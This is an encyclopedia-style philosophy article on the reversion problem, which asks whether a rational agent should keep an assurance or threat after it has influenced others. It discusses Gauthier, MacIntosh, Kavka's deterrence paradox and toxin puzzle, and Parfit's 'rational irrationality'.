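# Whether to Keep a Commitment After It Has Influenced Others

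## The choice left after a commitment has influenced others

The reversion problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of practical rationality, which studies what it is rational to intend and do. It concerns commitments that benefit the agent who makes them by influencing other people. A farmer gets help with her harvest because a neighbour trusts her to return the favour, and a government escapes attack because its enemy believes it would strike back. By the time such a commitment falls due, it has often done all the good it can, and keeping it would only leave the agent worse off. The agent then seems to have reason to go back to the stance it had before committing, which is why Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, speaks of reversion. Much of the debate responds to David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defended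 keeping agreements as rational even where breaking them would benefit the agent more.

In the standard theory of choice, an agent's values are what it ultimately wants, ranked. They need not be selfish, since someone may want above all that nobody gets hurt. An outcome's utility is a number that shows how highly the outcome ranks. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the chance of that outcome. An agent maximizes when it chooses the option with the highest expected utility by the values it has when choosing. On what MacIntosh calls the received theory, an action is rational if the agent believes that it maximizes, and an intention is rational if it is an intention to do such an action. This theory is plausible when the outcome depends on the agent alone. It is much less so when other people predict what the agent will do and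 act on their prediction, because an intention can then help or harm the agent before the agent acts on it.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a second mover

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They are usually described as prisoners, and defecting means testifying against the other. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, MacIntosh (1991) gives 4 to a player who defects against a cooperator, 3 to each player if both cooperate, 2 to each if both defect, and 1 to a player who cooperates with a defector. Higher numbers mean less time in jail. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one more by defecting, with 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. So two players who each maximize their own score both defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

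In that form of the game, neither player can influence the other's choice. In the multi-stage prisoner's dilemma they can, though they still play only once. Each player first picks a strategy and takes on a disposition, or settled tendency, to follow it. The players then meet, try to read each other's dispositions, and may promise to cooperate. Afterward, they part and choose whether to cooperate.

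The useful disposition here is selective. MacIntosh describes an agent who cooperates only with those who share her disposition. Habitual defectors cannot exploit her, because she defects on them too, and she can take advantage of anyone naive enough to cooperate with everyone.

Now suppose the partner moves first. He will cooperate if he sees that she is disposed to reciprocate, and defect if he does not. Before he moves, she does better to become a reciprocator, because that gets her 3 instead of 2. Once he has cooperated, she can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, and she cannot change his move. The disposition that raised her outcome from 2 to 3 now keeps her from getting 4. Hiding his move from her would not help, because defecting gets her one unit more whether he cooperated or defected.

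The case is older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to David Hume, who imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither feels any kindness toward the other, and each expects that any help he gives won't be returned, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) retells the story with crops that ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens first would gladly help with the second harvest in exchange for help with her own. But once she has been helped, returning the help would only leave her worse off. Her neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help her.

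### The deterrence paradox

The other case has much higher stakes. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nuclear power that can probably prevent an attack, but only if it really intends to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger everyone else.

Kavka mainly asked whether it could be morally right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. For reversion, the relevant question is whether forming and fulfilling the intention would be rational, meaning that it would serve the agent's values, whatever those are. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that the two questions merge when the agent's ends are morally good and urgent enough. MacIntosh's case is of this kind. His defender, the head of a superpower, ranks outcomes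 by the total harm to all parties, including the enemy's people. She most prefers no attack, then an attack to which she does not respond, and last an attack followed by retaliation, because retaliation would add a second catastrophe to the first.

Some made-up figures show how sharply the two stages pull apart. Let no attack count as 0, an attack without retaliation as −100, and an attack with retaliation as −200. Suppose the chance of attack is 90 percent if she makes no threat and 5 percent if she sincerely threatens to retaliate. Before the enemy decides, her options look like this:

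- No threat: 0.90 × (−100) + 0.10 × 0 = −90
- Sincere threat: 0.05 × (−200) + 0.95 × 0 = −10

Making the threat is much better, even though the −10 already includes the full harm of carrying it out. It would still be better if it only brought the chance of attack below 45 percent. But one time in twenty the attack comes anyway, and she must then choose between retaliating, at −200, and holding back, at −100. The threat was justified because it made an attack less likely, and there is no longer any attack to prevent.

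This does not show that she miscalculated, since she knew about the 5 percent and allowed for it. Her calculations for the earlier and later choices are both sound, but they are about different things. Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, explains that the threat was meant to raise the attacker's estimate of the chance that an attack would bring retaliation, and so make him less likely to attack. Once he has attacked, neither his estimate nor the earlier chance of an attack matters to her.

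### Intending, assuring and threatening

We usually intend to do something because we want to do it or want its results. The defender's intention is odd because she wants to have it but has no wish to act on it. Kavka says that such an intention has "autonomous effects", meaning effects that do not depend on whether anyone performs the intended act. If the intention works as she hopes, she never has to act on it.

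An agent may be unable to gain the effects of a commitment without being prepared to carry it out. Gauthier argues that to give a sincere assurance, one must intend to do what one says and believe that one will do it. An agent who considers herself rational cannot believe this if she expects to have sufficient reason not to do it. So if retaliating will be irrational, a rational agent may be unable to form the intention to retaliate that would have kept her safe.

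This is one reason to distinguish intentions from dispositions, although Gauthier often uses the words interchangeably. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh suggests that a disposition might be just a habit or reflex that makes the agent behave in a certain way, whatever she then values. It can be rational to acquire a reflex even if the behaviour it produces is not rational, just as someone can have good reason to build a machine that has no reasons of its own. An intention is more closely tied to what the agent considers good reasons for acting.

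Commitments also differ in how fulfilling them affects the agent, and much of the later argument depends on this difference. An assurance is a commitment whose fulfilment, if things go as expected, leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. The second mover's commitment is an assurance because she ends with 3, whereas she would have had 2 without it. A threat is a conditional commitment whose fulfilment would leave the agent worse off than if she had never made it. The defender who retaliates ends at −200, whereas without the threat she would have lost at most 100, from an unanswered attack.

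| | Before the others act | After the others have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (assurance) | Commit: 3. Do not commit: 2. | Keep the commitment: 3. Go back on it: 4. |
| Deterrence paradox (threat) | Commit: −10 expected. Do not commit: −90 expected. | If the attack comes, keep the commitment: −200. Go back on it: −100. |

Gauthier notes that assurances and threats succeed in different ways. An assurance succeeds when the agent has to choose whether to keep a commitment that would now leave her worse off, because that means her partner has done his part, whereas a threat succeeds when she never faces that choice. In his example of a threat, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the whole lane fall into ruin, though she would rather maintain it alone than lose it.

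The tone of a commitment doesn't show which kind it is. MacIntosh describes a partner who will make it 80 percent likely that he cooperates, provided the agent makes it certain that she will cooperate after him. With the payoffs above, her expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, more than the 2 she would get otherwise. Her commitment sounds like a friendly offer of cooperation, but it has the structure of a threat because, if she is unlucky, she must cooperate with someone who has just defected and get 1 when she could have had 2.

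### What makes the choice hard

Most real commitments are easier to keep than the ones in these two cases, because the agent has an ordinary reason to keep them. The two cases are designed to exclude such reasons.

The parties deal with each other only once, and the outcome won't affect how anyone else treats the agent. Gauthier's farmer is selling her farm and retiring to Florida, so she has no future harvests to consider and no neighbours whose opinion could hurt her. If a good reputation were worth more than one unit to the second mover, cooperating would maximize their payoff and the choice would need no further explanation. The same holds for a defender who could prevent the next war by retaliating against this attack.

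The agent does not value keeping her word for its own sake. The farmer does not care about her neighbour, and the defender, as MacIntosh sets up the case, cares only about keeping harm as small as possible. The objection that a decent person would feel bound by a promise changes the example, though MacIntosh takes very seriously the idea that such a change might be the solution.

Bluffing must also fail. If the defender could fake the intention perfectly, she would get the 5 percent chance of attack without having to retaliate, for an expected −5, and would have no reason to be sincere. The literature usually stipulates that the other side can see through her, but detection doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that an exposed bluff puts the chance of attack back at 90 percent. On the figures above, a sincere threat is then better once the chance of exposure passes about 6 percent. The second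 mover can bluff at a higher risk of exposure. A successful fake gets her 4 and an exposed one gets her 2, so sincerity is better for her only if the partner would catch her more than half the time.

Finally, she has no device, delegate or drug that would lock in her behaviour whatever she later wants. A machine that retaliates automatically may deter very well, but it would leave her with no decision to make. Lewis lists such a machine, along with a workable bluff and a staked reputation, among the things that remove the paradox.

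These arguments may apply to few actual situations. Kavka concedes that bluffing is generally promising and that few real cases of deterrence will meet his conditions. Lewis goes further and calls the paradox "completely bogus" as a picture of American nuclear policy. Realistic cases of assurance are easier to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of a car buyer who has paid while the seller still holds the title. It also observes that people can often predict one another's choices, and that firms and countries may be even easier to predict because they may have to deliberate in public. Gauthier thinks sincerity serves an agent better than deception often enough to deserve a theory. That seems right for harvests and car sales, where the partner needs only a fair chance of spotting a cheat. Nuclear war is better treated as a test of principle, because a theory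 of rationality that implies the wrong choice there contains an error, even if the situation rarely arises.

### The question and the answers to it

In this debate, the "endgame" is the last stage of a single encounter, when the others have acted and only the committed agent has yet to choose. The term does not refer to the closing rounds of a long series of games, where a player might still be reacting to earlier rounds.

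The reversion question is whether a rational agent should keep her commitment after it has influenced others or return to her earlier stance. If she should return to it, others who foresee this will not respond to the commitment, and it loses the advantage that made it worth making. A theory that recommends committing in order to influence others would then be recommending a commitment that cannot influence them.

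One answer is that the agent should go back on her commitment. Lewis takes this view of the deterrence paradox: forming the intention is right and acting on it is wrong, which is no contradiction because they are two different acts. Gauthier holds that she should keep a commitment that was worth making, although he changed his mind about what "worth making" requires, and therefore about threats. A third approach relies on plans and policies settled in advance, and draws on the work of Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen on intention and on choices made in sequence. MacIntosh proposes that a rational agent's values change when she commits herself, so that by the endgame she most wants to keep the commitment. Anyone who defends keeping commitments must also say when an agent may drop one, for instance on discovering that no threat could ever have influenced this particular attacker. MacIntosh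 must also defend the idea that wanting something can be rational merely because it is useful to want it, which many philosophers doubt.

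## The case for going back

Once the partner has cooperated, the second mover already has the benefit of her commitment, and she keeps that benefit whether she cooperates or defects. Her choice now only determines whether she gets 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so by her own values she should defect.

The same reasoning applies to the defender after an attack. Her threat lowered the risk of attack, but this doesn't count in favour of retaliating, because she has already had that benefit whether or not she retaliates.

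A choice can affect only what happens after it. The commitment has already influenced others, and breaking it now would not undo what that achieved. Only the later consequences depend on whether the agent keeps it, and in these cases they are better if she breaks it. A rational agent always chooses the option that does best by her values, so she should break the commitment. It is hard to deny that the past is fixed, and the payoffs are stipulated in the examples. Anyone who thinks she should keep the commitment must therefore deny either that a rational agent always chooses this way or that her values are still what they were.

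MacIntosh considers whether the defender's earlier intention could itself give her a reason to carry it out. The answer may depend on what an intention is. If it is like a promise to oneself, it gives a reason only to someone who cares about keeping such promises, and the defender cares only about harm. If she resolved to treat her intention as a conclusive reason, she has reason to stop doing so after an attack, because continuing would only cause more harm. If intending means closing the question and not thinking about it again, the attack gives her strong reason to reopen it, because thinking again would save lives.

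### How the commitment unravels

So far the others have already acted. The trouble spreads backward once they can predict what she will do. In the case of the second mover, it goes like this:

1. The partner knows the payoffs and knows that she maximizes. He works out that if he cooperates, she will defect and get 4 instead of 3.
2. He would get 1 by cooperating with a defector and 2 by defecting himself. So he defects.
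3. She can foresee this. Her assurance leaves her with 2, exactly what she would have had without it.
4. She can't fix the problem by committing herself more earnestly. To give a sincere assurance she must expect to keep it, and she has just worked out that she won't.

So her commitment cannot influence him, and she cannot sincerely make it. The same reasoning applies to the defender's threat, so it does not make an attack less likely.

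The commitment can fail even if the partner isn't certain that she maximizes. If he thinks she will reciprocate with probability *p*, he expects 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from cooperating, which is more than 2 only if *p* is more than one half. The commitment therefore fails if he thinks she is more likely to breach it than to keep it.

Game theorists get the same result by a standard method. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation that might arise, and strategies are in equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is in equilibrium in the whole game and in every later part that forms a game of its own, whether or not play ever reaches that part. One can find such strategies in a short game by working backward from the last move. The second mover does better by defecting whether her partner has cooperated or defected,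 so she defects either way, and the first mover then does better by defecting too. In the only subgame perfect outcome, each gets 2.

In that example, the condition excludes nothing that ordinary equilibrium would have allowed, but in the deterrence paradox it does. Suppose the enemy prefers an unanswered attack to no attack, and no attack to an attack followed by retaliation. If the defender plans to retaliate and the enemy does not attack, neither could do better by changing plans alone. The enemy would suffer retaliation if it attacked, and the defender loses nothing by her plan because the attack never comes. These strategies are therefore in equilibrium, but they are not subgame perfect, because the defender would do better not to retaliate if the enemy did attack.

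The economist Reinhard Selten devised the condition to exclude behaviour of this kind. He first called it "perfect", but changed the name in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* because the condition left some difficulties about the unreached parts of a game unsolved. When Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Karl-Göran Mäler explained in his *Award ceremony speech* that many threats and promises are empty because the player would have no interest in carrying them out when the time came. In *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, Gul (1997) ranks credibility among the three most important ideas in noncooperative game theory and credits it to Selten. Gul adds that players who meet repeatedly can make credible threats and promises that they couldn't make in a single encounter, which is why the reversion problem is restricted to single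 encounters.

Subgame perfection assumes that each player will maximize at every point. Gauthier, for one, disputes that assumption, so the method is not independent evidence that going back is rational. It does establish that no bare assurance or threat of this kind can work between players who accept the assumption and know this about each other.

### Intending what one has reason not to do

The last step of the unravelling, that she cannot even form the intention, is the most surprising, since people easily form intentions all day. The best-known defender of this step is Kavka, whose paper on nuclear deterrence presents three paradoxes.

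Kavka calls three claims paradoxes because each contradicts a principle that most people accept without argument. The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, although people generally think that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. The second is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, while someone who wants vengeance at any cost can. This contradicts the belief that the right act is the one a good person would do. The third is that it might therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, although people generally think that nobody should deliberately become less virtuous.

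The second paradox matters most here. The defender can see conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she doesn't treat them as conclusive for her, she is not morally good, and if she does but is still disposed to retaliate, she is not rational. She could swear to herself that she will retaliate, but Kavka says this would only be trying to form the intention. Even if swearing it produced a disposition to retaliate, that disposition would not be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to rest on the agent's view of the reasons for the act.

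Kavka traces the puzzle to the position of an intention between two acts. The intention is the end of one act, forming it, and the start of another, carrying it out. One can therefore judge it by what forming it achieves or by what carrying it out achieves. The two judgements usually agree, but in the deterrence paradox they conflict, so one has to ask which should count.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the same difficulty without the horror of nuclear war or an intention to act only if something else happens. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due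 to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and therefore you don't intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. Kavka imagines you muttering "I will drink that toxin" over and over as midnight approaches.

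The intention to drink has the structure of an assurance, because a person who formed it and then drank would end up far better off than if she had never formed it. The difficulty therefore arises for assurances as well as threats. The million dollars is an excellent reason to form the intention, but it isn't a reason to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because people's reasons for acting constrain what they can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe, even when a different belief would benefit them.

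Some philosophers agree that retaliating would be irrational but think a rational agent can intend it anyway. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) answers five arguments that this is impossible. One is that a rational agent is by definition disposed to act rationally, so she can't have an intention that would lead her to act irrationally. Kroon replies that an agent may be rational even if she would act irrationally in a situation she is doing her best to avoid, just as a glass may be fragile even if it wouldn't break under certain freak conditions.

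The argument Kroon finds most plausible is close to Kavka's. When the defender asks herself what to do if the attack comes, she reasons from her current values, which make retaliation pointless. Kroon answers that she also has emotions. She imagines her country destroyed after everything she did to prevent it, finds that she wants revenge, and decides within that imagined situation to retaliate. Her enemies know that people react this way, so they have reason to be afraid.

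This may well describe how nuclear deterrence works on real people. But Kroon agrees that a fully rational agent would not retaliate if the attack came, so the deterrent depends on the risk that she will stop being fully rational. The account also doesn't carry over easily to assurances. A farmer who imagines her own harvest safely in the barn feels no rush of passion to help a neighbour she doesn't care about, and it is hard to think of an emotion that would make someone drink the toxin.

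### Rational irrationality

Gauthier argues that if an agent's disposition to keep her commitments was worth acquiring, acting on it is rational. Derek Parfit denies this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example based on the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling.

A robber breaks into your house and orders you to open the safe that holds your gold. If you don't open it within five minutes, he will start shooting your children one by one, and the police are fifteen minutes away. Even if you give him the gold, he may kill you all so that no one can describe his car to the police. Refusing is also dangerous, since he may shoot one child to show that he means it. So you drink a drug that makes you very irrational for a short time. When he threatens the children again, you tell him that you love them and that he should please go ahead. Since threats no longer work on you, he might as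 well run.

Taking the drug is clearly rational, but what you do under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this combination "rational irrationality". Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is useful, because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless, and is therefore rational on anyone's theory.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit answers by changing the case so that the robber sees you take the drug and already knows what it does. You don't need to do anything to convince him. Before he leaves, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, and you beat your children because you love them. The drugged state still protects you, but these acts only do harm. If every act that came from an advantageous disposition were rational, these acts would be rational too, and Parfit finds that hard to believe.

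The revised case seems to require accepting only that a useful disposition can produce foolish acts, and it is a convincing counterexample to the general principle. But it doesn't settle what the second mover should do. The robber will leave whether or not you burn anything, whereas the second mover's partner cooperates only because he expects her to cooperate in return. Someone could hold that it is rational to do the particular thing others were counting on without holding that it is rational to do whatever a useful disposition causes. A drugged person may also be barely choosing at all.

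Another of Parfit's examples involves no drug. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that it is rational to do only what is best for oneself, and that what is best depends on how one's life feels. By that standard she acts irrationally when she overworks, and she does so knowingly and freely. But with a weaker desire she would find her work boring, and her life would be worse on the whole. So she has good reason to keep the desire even though it sometimes leads her to act irrationally. A second mover who managed to become trustworthy could think of her own promise-keeping in the same way.

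Believing that keeping promises is always rational might make it easier to become trustworthy. Parfit grants that such a belief could be very useful, but its usefulness is no evidence that it is true. The belief would also be hard to acquire. A person who wanted it only for its benefits might need a hypnotist to instill it and then make her forget the treatment, because she could hardly keep the belief if she remembered where it came from.

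### Locking in the behaviour

This view implies that if an agent will go back on her commitment when she can reconsider it, she should try to arrange things so that reconsidering makes no difference.

According to MacIntosh, an agent can arrange for things that she can't directly intend to do. Intending to retaliate is rational only if retaliating would achieve something, and after an attack it would achieve nothing. But setting up a machine that will retaliate can be rational, because it makes an attack much less likely. If the billionaire offered the million dollars for drinking the toxin right now, you would have no trouble drinking it. Pressing a button that arms the machine is the same kind of ordinary act, because its benefit is still to come.

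The figures from the two cases show how much a lock is worth. A machine that lowered the chance of attack as much as a sincere threat does would improve the defender's expected outcome by 80, so she should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it. The second mover should be willing to give up anything less than one unit for a device that made her reciprocate. In both cases, the lock affects what the other side does only if they know about it.

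Kavka suggests that a defender could hand the decision whether to retaliate to people known to be eager to punish an attack, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If she has neither, she could leave it to her own future self, after making that self willing to retaliate, for example through a re-education programme. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

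The defender who trains herself to be vengeful takes an unusual kind of risk. A driver who speeds to get a sick passenger to hospital risks killing someone by accident, but the defender risks one day killing someone on purpose, as a mild young man does when he joins a violent gang.

Less drastic locks add a penalty. In the toxin puzzle, your son suggests signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Either would give you a strong reason to drink, so you could then intend to. The puzzle depends on a clause in the billionaire's contract that forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis.

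The traditional example of locking in is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without going to them. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, retells it with an office worker who wants to go home to dinner but whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens. He expects that when his friends call him in, he will want to join them. The social theorist Jon Elster's advice is to take a different route home, which removes the option before it tempts him.

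Ulysses expects to want something different later, whereas the defender's values stay the same and only her situation changes. But both need protection from future choices that would be rational at the time.

Verbeek objects that such devices take away freedom that the agent might have wanted to use. His main complaint is that they give the decision itself no weight. People often just decide to go home and then go, and they seem justified in doing so. Scott Shapiro has suggested that a genuine decision itself makes the alternative unavailable. Verbeek thinks this would make deciding a miracle cure for weakness of will. It would also explain only why Ulysses can't enter the bar, when the question was why he shouldn't.

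A similar question arises about every kind of lock. When the defender's machine fires, or she retaliates by reflex after being re-educated, is that an action she chooses at the time? MacIntosh argues that it is at least part of an action. The defender adopted the mechanism because she wanted something that would retaliate if she were attacked. If the attack comes, the retaliation is part of what she set out to do, and she is responsible for it.

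But it doesn't follow that she chooses it after the attack. In MacIntosh's example, a poisoner puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup. After the victim drinks the soup, the poisoner regrets what he did, but there is no antidote. The victim dies while the poisoner holds his hand, weeping and apologizing. The poisoner killed him freely, voluntarily and rationally, yet did not choose to kill him at any time after he drank the soup.

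The defender with a machine is in the same position. She acted rationally when she armed it, but she may wish she could stop the missiles once they launch. If someone then offered her a way to switch the machine off, she would have every reason to take it. Locking in her response therefore gives her the benefit of a commitment, but it doesn't show that a rational agent would keep a commitment she could break.

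### What this view costs

People often have no way to lock in a commitment. Two farmers may have no court to enforce their bargain and nothing to leave as a deposit, and many promises concern things that no machine could do. An agent known to go back on her commitments then loses the cooperation that a trustworthy person would get and the protection that a sincere threat would give. She also misses out on the billionaire's offer, which expires at midnight.

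Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if she never does what she believes will be worse for her, and he accepts that this puts her at a disadvantage. People who know this about her will leave her out of any mutually beneficial agreement that would require her to give something up when her turn came. She could avoid being left out by seeming trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, but only if she can hide what she is like. Parfit imagines cheap and accurate lie detectors, which would make this deception impossible for everyone.

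Gauthier eventually accepted a similar drawback for apocalyptic threats. Kroon reports that in 1994 Gauthier conceded that a rational person cannot form some intentions that would benefit her.

None of this proves that the view is wrong. MacIntosh points out that we can't infer that something is true from the fact that we would be better off if it were. Parfit adds that an agent who believes in always doing what is best for herself should make herself trustworthy if she can, because she would be better off. If she could and doesn't, she can't blame the theory, just as a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate isn't to blame if the patient stays and dies.

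But an agent may be unable to change her dispositions, with no drug to take and no delegate to appoint, and then the advice to lock in her behaviour is useless to her. Gauthier's farmer is in this position. She would gain by being someone who returns her neighbour's help, but they both know she isn't.

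## Gauthier's case for keeping it: the commitment was worth making

Gauthier's farmer harvests alone because she and her neighbour both know how she will reason once she has his help. Gauthier takes this as evidence that she is reasoning badly, while defenders of going back on the commitment see it as bad luck. He argues that people deliberate to get what they value, so if one way of deliberating predictably gets them less than another would, a rational agent will use the better one. For him, deliberation succeeds when the agent's life goes as well as possible by her own values.

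To pass this test, a way of deliberating has to let the agent's reasons for making a commitment still count when she decides whether to keep it. Gauthier tried two ways of doing this. In the 1980s, he asked whether the agent could expect to benefit from the commitment when she made it, and in 1994 he asked whether it had actually left her better off.

### Judging an act by the disposition behind it

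On the received theory, an agent asks whether each act maximizes her expected utility. Gauthier's first theory, which he published in 1984 and developed in *Morals by Agreement*, applies this test to her dispositions instead. She should adopt the disposition with the highest expected utility, counting its effects on other people as well as the acts it would lead to. An act is then rational if it expresses a disposition whose adoption maximized her expected utility.

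The first theory supports keeping the commitment in both standard cases. With an assurance, the second mover does best by becoming a reciprocator before her partner moves, so it is rational for her to cooperate when her turn comes. With a threat, the defender does best by threatening sincerely before the enemy decides whether to attack, so it is rational for her to retaliate if the attack comes.

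But why should an act be rational just because the disposition behind it was worth adopting? One argument MacIntosh finds in Gauthier's early work starts from a premise Kavka shares, that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Intending to retaliate is rational, because it maximizes, so retaliating must be rational too. Kavka argues instead that because retaliating is irrational, a rational agent can't intend it. The shared premise rules out saying that the intention is rational and the act irrational, but it doesn't show which of those claims to give up.

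MacIntosh also considers a more ambitious version of the argument. Rationality, unlike truth, may depend on what maximizes, so that anything a maximizing intention requires is rational too. He replies that the intention to retaliate only has to be capable of causing retaliation, which it can be whether or not retaliating is rational.

Gauthier also appealed to consistency. Lewis had approved of the intention to retaliate while condemning the act, and Gauthier replied that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require the acts. The defender's intention protects her, and retaliation would be an unwelcome side effect of having it. She can want it to be true that she would retaliate and still think that retaliating would be irrational.

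A related argument concerns the agent's integrity. As Kroon reads the 1984 paper, Gauthier finds it odd to say that the defender formed her intention rationally and then became irrational by following it, when nothing inside her has changed. Kroon objects that the threat to her integrity arises earlier, when she forms the intention. In any other context she would reject such pointless destruction, so it is hard to see how she could intend it and keep her integrity.

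In early versions, Gauthier tried to derive his theory from the received one. He argued that an agent who accepts the received theory would be better off believing his instead, so by her own standard it is rational to switch. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection. If the received theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the received theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational by its standard. The objection seems decisive against the derivation, and Gauthier later argued for his theory directly.

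### Asking the same question after the attack

The objection that Vorobej raises in *Gauthier on Deterrence* is more damaging, because it works even if acts do take their rationality from dispositions. As MacIntosh reports the argument, the disposition that maximizes before an attack is not the one that maximizes afterward. MacIntosh develops this by applying Gauthier's principle at three times:

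- Before the attack, a disposition to retaliate has an expected utility of −10, and a disposition to hold back has −90. The defender should be disposed to retaliate.
- Just after the attack, while she is deciding how to respond, there is nothing left to deter. A disposition to retaliate now leads to −200 and a disposition to hold back leads to −100. She should be disposed to hold back.
- At the moment of acting, she should act on the disposition that it maximized to adopt. But she had reason to adopt one disposition before the attack and the opposite one just after it, and she cannot act on both.

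Vorobej concludes that retaliating is irrational by Gauthier's own test. Since it is rational to intend only rational acts, intending to retaliate is irrational too, and the new theory leads to the same choices as the received theory it was meant to replace. MacIntosh adds that the principle is incoherent as a general rule. The defender should make herself unable to hold back before the attack and arrange to hold back after it, but if she succeeds at either, she can't do the other.

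The argument applies just as well to assurances, because the second mover's disposition to reciprocate stops maximizing once her partner has cooperated.

To avoid this result, Gauthier needs a reason to let the earlier disposition govern the act. MacIntosh says he can think of none that isn't made up for the purpose. The disposition not to retaliate is the one that maximizes the agent's utility when she acts. It is also the more recent one, and in other cases we would say an agent should follow her most recent rational intention.

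One of Gauthier's replies is that the defender should not recalculate. She already allowed for the harm of retaliating when she made the threat, so counting it again after the attack would be double counting. MacIntosh answers that the later calculation is a new one, because the defender no longer has any chance of deterrence to weigh against that harm.

Gauthier could also say that she should become the kind of person who stands by her dispositions, since otherwise nobody would fear them. But the same problem arises for being that kind of person, because it is best to be someone who never reconsiders only until the attack, after which it is best to be someone who does.

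A bolder reply is that the critics beg the question by judging the defender's act by her present values. On Gauthier's theory, she should judge it by the disposition she rationally adopted, and dropping that disposition would not express it. MacIntosh responds that the earlier disposition has authority over her only if it is rational to have. Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if having it maximizes, and after the attack this one no longer does.

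In correspondence with MacIntosh, Gauthier suggested that an agent whose commitments lapse once they have done their work never had the most advantageous way of deliberating. Other people would know that her commitments were empty, so she would gain nothing from them. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks this doesn't show that a better way of deliberating is available to her. The defender would benefit from a disposition that was still rational to act on after an attack, but it doesn't follow that such a disposition exists, given that she still wants above all to minimize harm.

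Gauthier might insist that his test applies only once, to a way of deliberating for a whole life, not at every stage. That would stop the reversion, and it would suit a theory whose aim is a life that goes well. But once the attack has happened, the defender's life as a whole will go better if she doesn't retaliate, so considering her whole life doesn't favour her earlier calculation over her later one. Gauthier needs some other reason for her to act on what she expected before the attack instead of what she has since learned, and by 1994 he had decided that no such reason exists for threats.

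### What a failed threat teaches

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier points out that an agent whose threat has failed has learned something. She believed that threatening was her best course, and that belief, however reasonable, has turned out to be false. She may have foreseen this situation, and even thought it likely, but she didn't know it would happen. If she now carries out the threat, she ignores what she has learned.

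An agent whose assurance has succeeded has no reason to think that giving it was a mistake. The farmer's neighbour helps her, as she hoped he would, because she assured him that she would help in return. When her turn comes, she has every reason to think that the assurance was a good idea.

Gauthier therefore still let agents look back at their commitments, but he changed the test. On his second theory, an agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it will still leave her better off than if she had never made it. She judges whether the commitment was worth making by what she knows now, whereas on the first theory she judged by what she knew when she made it.

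### The harvest

The farmer could harvest alone, exchange help with her neighbour, or accept his help and give none in return. The last would be best for her, but Gauthier argues that she can't choose it as a course of action. She can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she can't plan to do both, because an assurance she intends to break isn't sincere. Of the courses of action she can choose as a whole, the best is to assure her neighbour of her help and then to help him.

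Gauthier imagines an objector who says that the farmer's reasons can change in weight. On this view, her strongest reason this week is that returning help is part of her best plan, but by the second harvest it is that helping will leave her worse off. Gauthier agrees that this can happen, but says that if the farmer foresees it, she can't sincerely assure anyone that she will help. He allows that she may later have good reason to change her mind about a commitment, for instance if circumstances turn out differently, but he leaves those cases aside.

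The objector could still accept that a rational farmer can't give the assurance, or say that she should make herself irrational if she can. Gauthier thinks the second reply depends on a false comparison between acts and beliefs. A useful belief may still be false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons about it. The objector assumes that the rationality of an act similarly depends only on whether it is the best option at the time, and concludes that a useful way of deliberating may still lead to irrational acts.

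Gauthier sees no reason to think that individual acts have such a standard. The purpose of deliberating is to serve the agent's values, so we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for them, including the assurances it enables her to give. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. He argues that if one account makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose and another doesn't, we should prefer the one that doesn't, but he doesn't accuse the objector of contradiction.

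This is a good answer to the charge that he mistakes a useful belief about rationality for a true one. It doesn't answer the reversion argument, which starts from the premise that we should judge ways of deliberating by their effects and is about when we should judge them.

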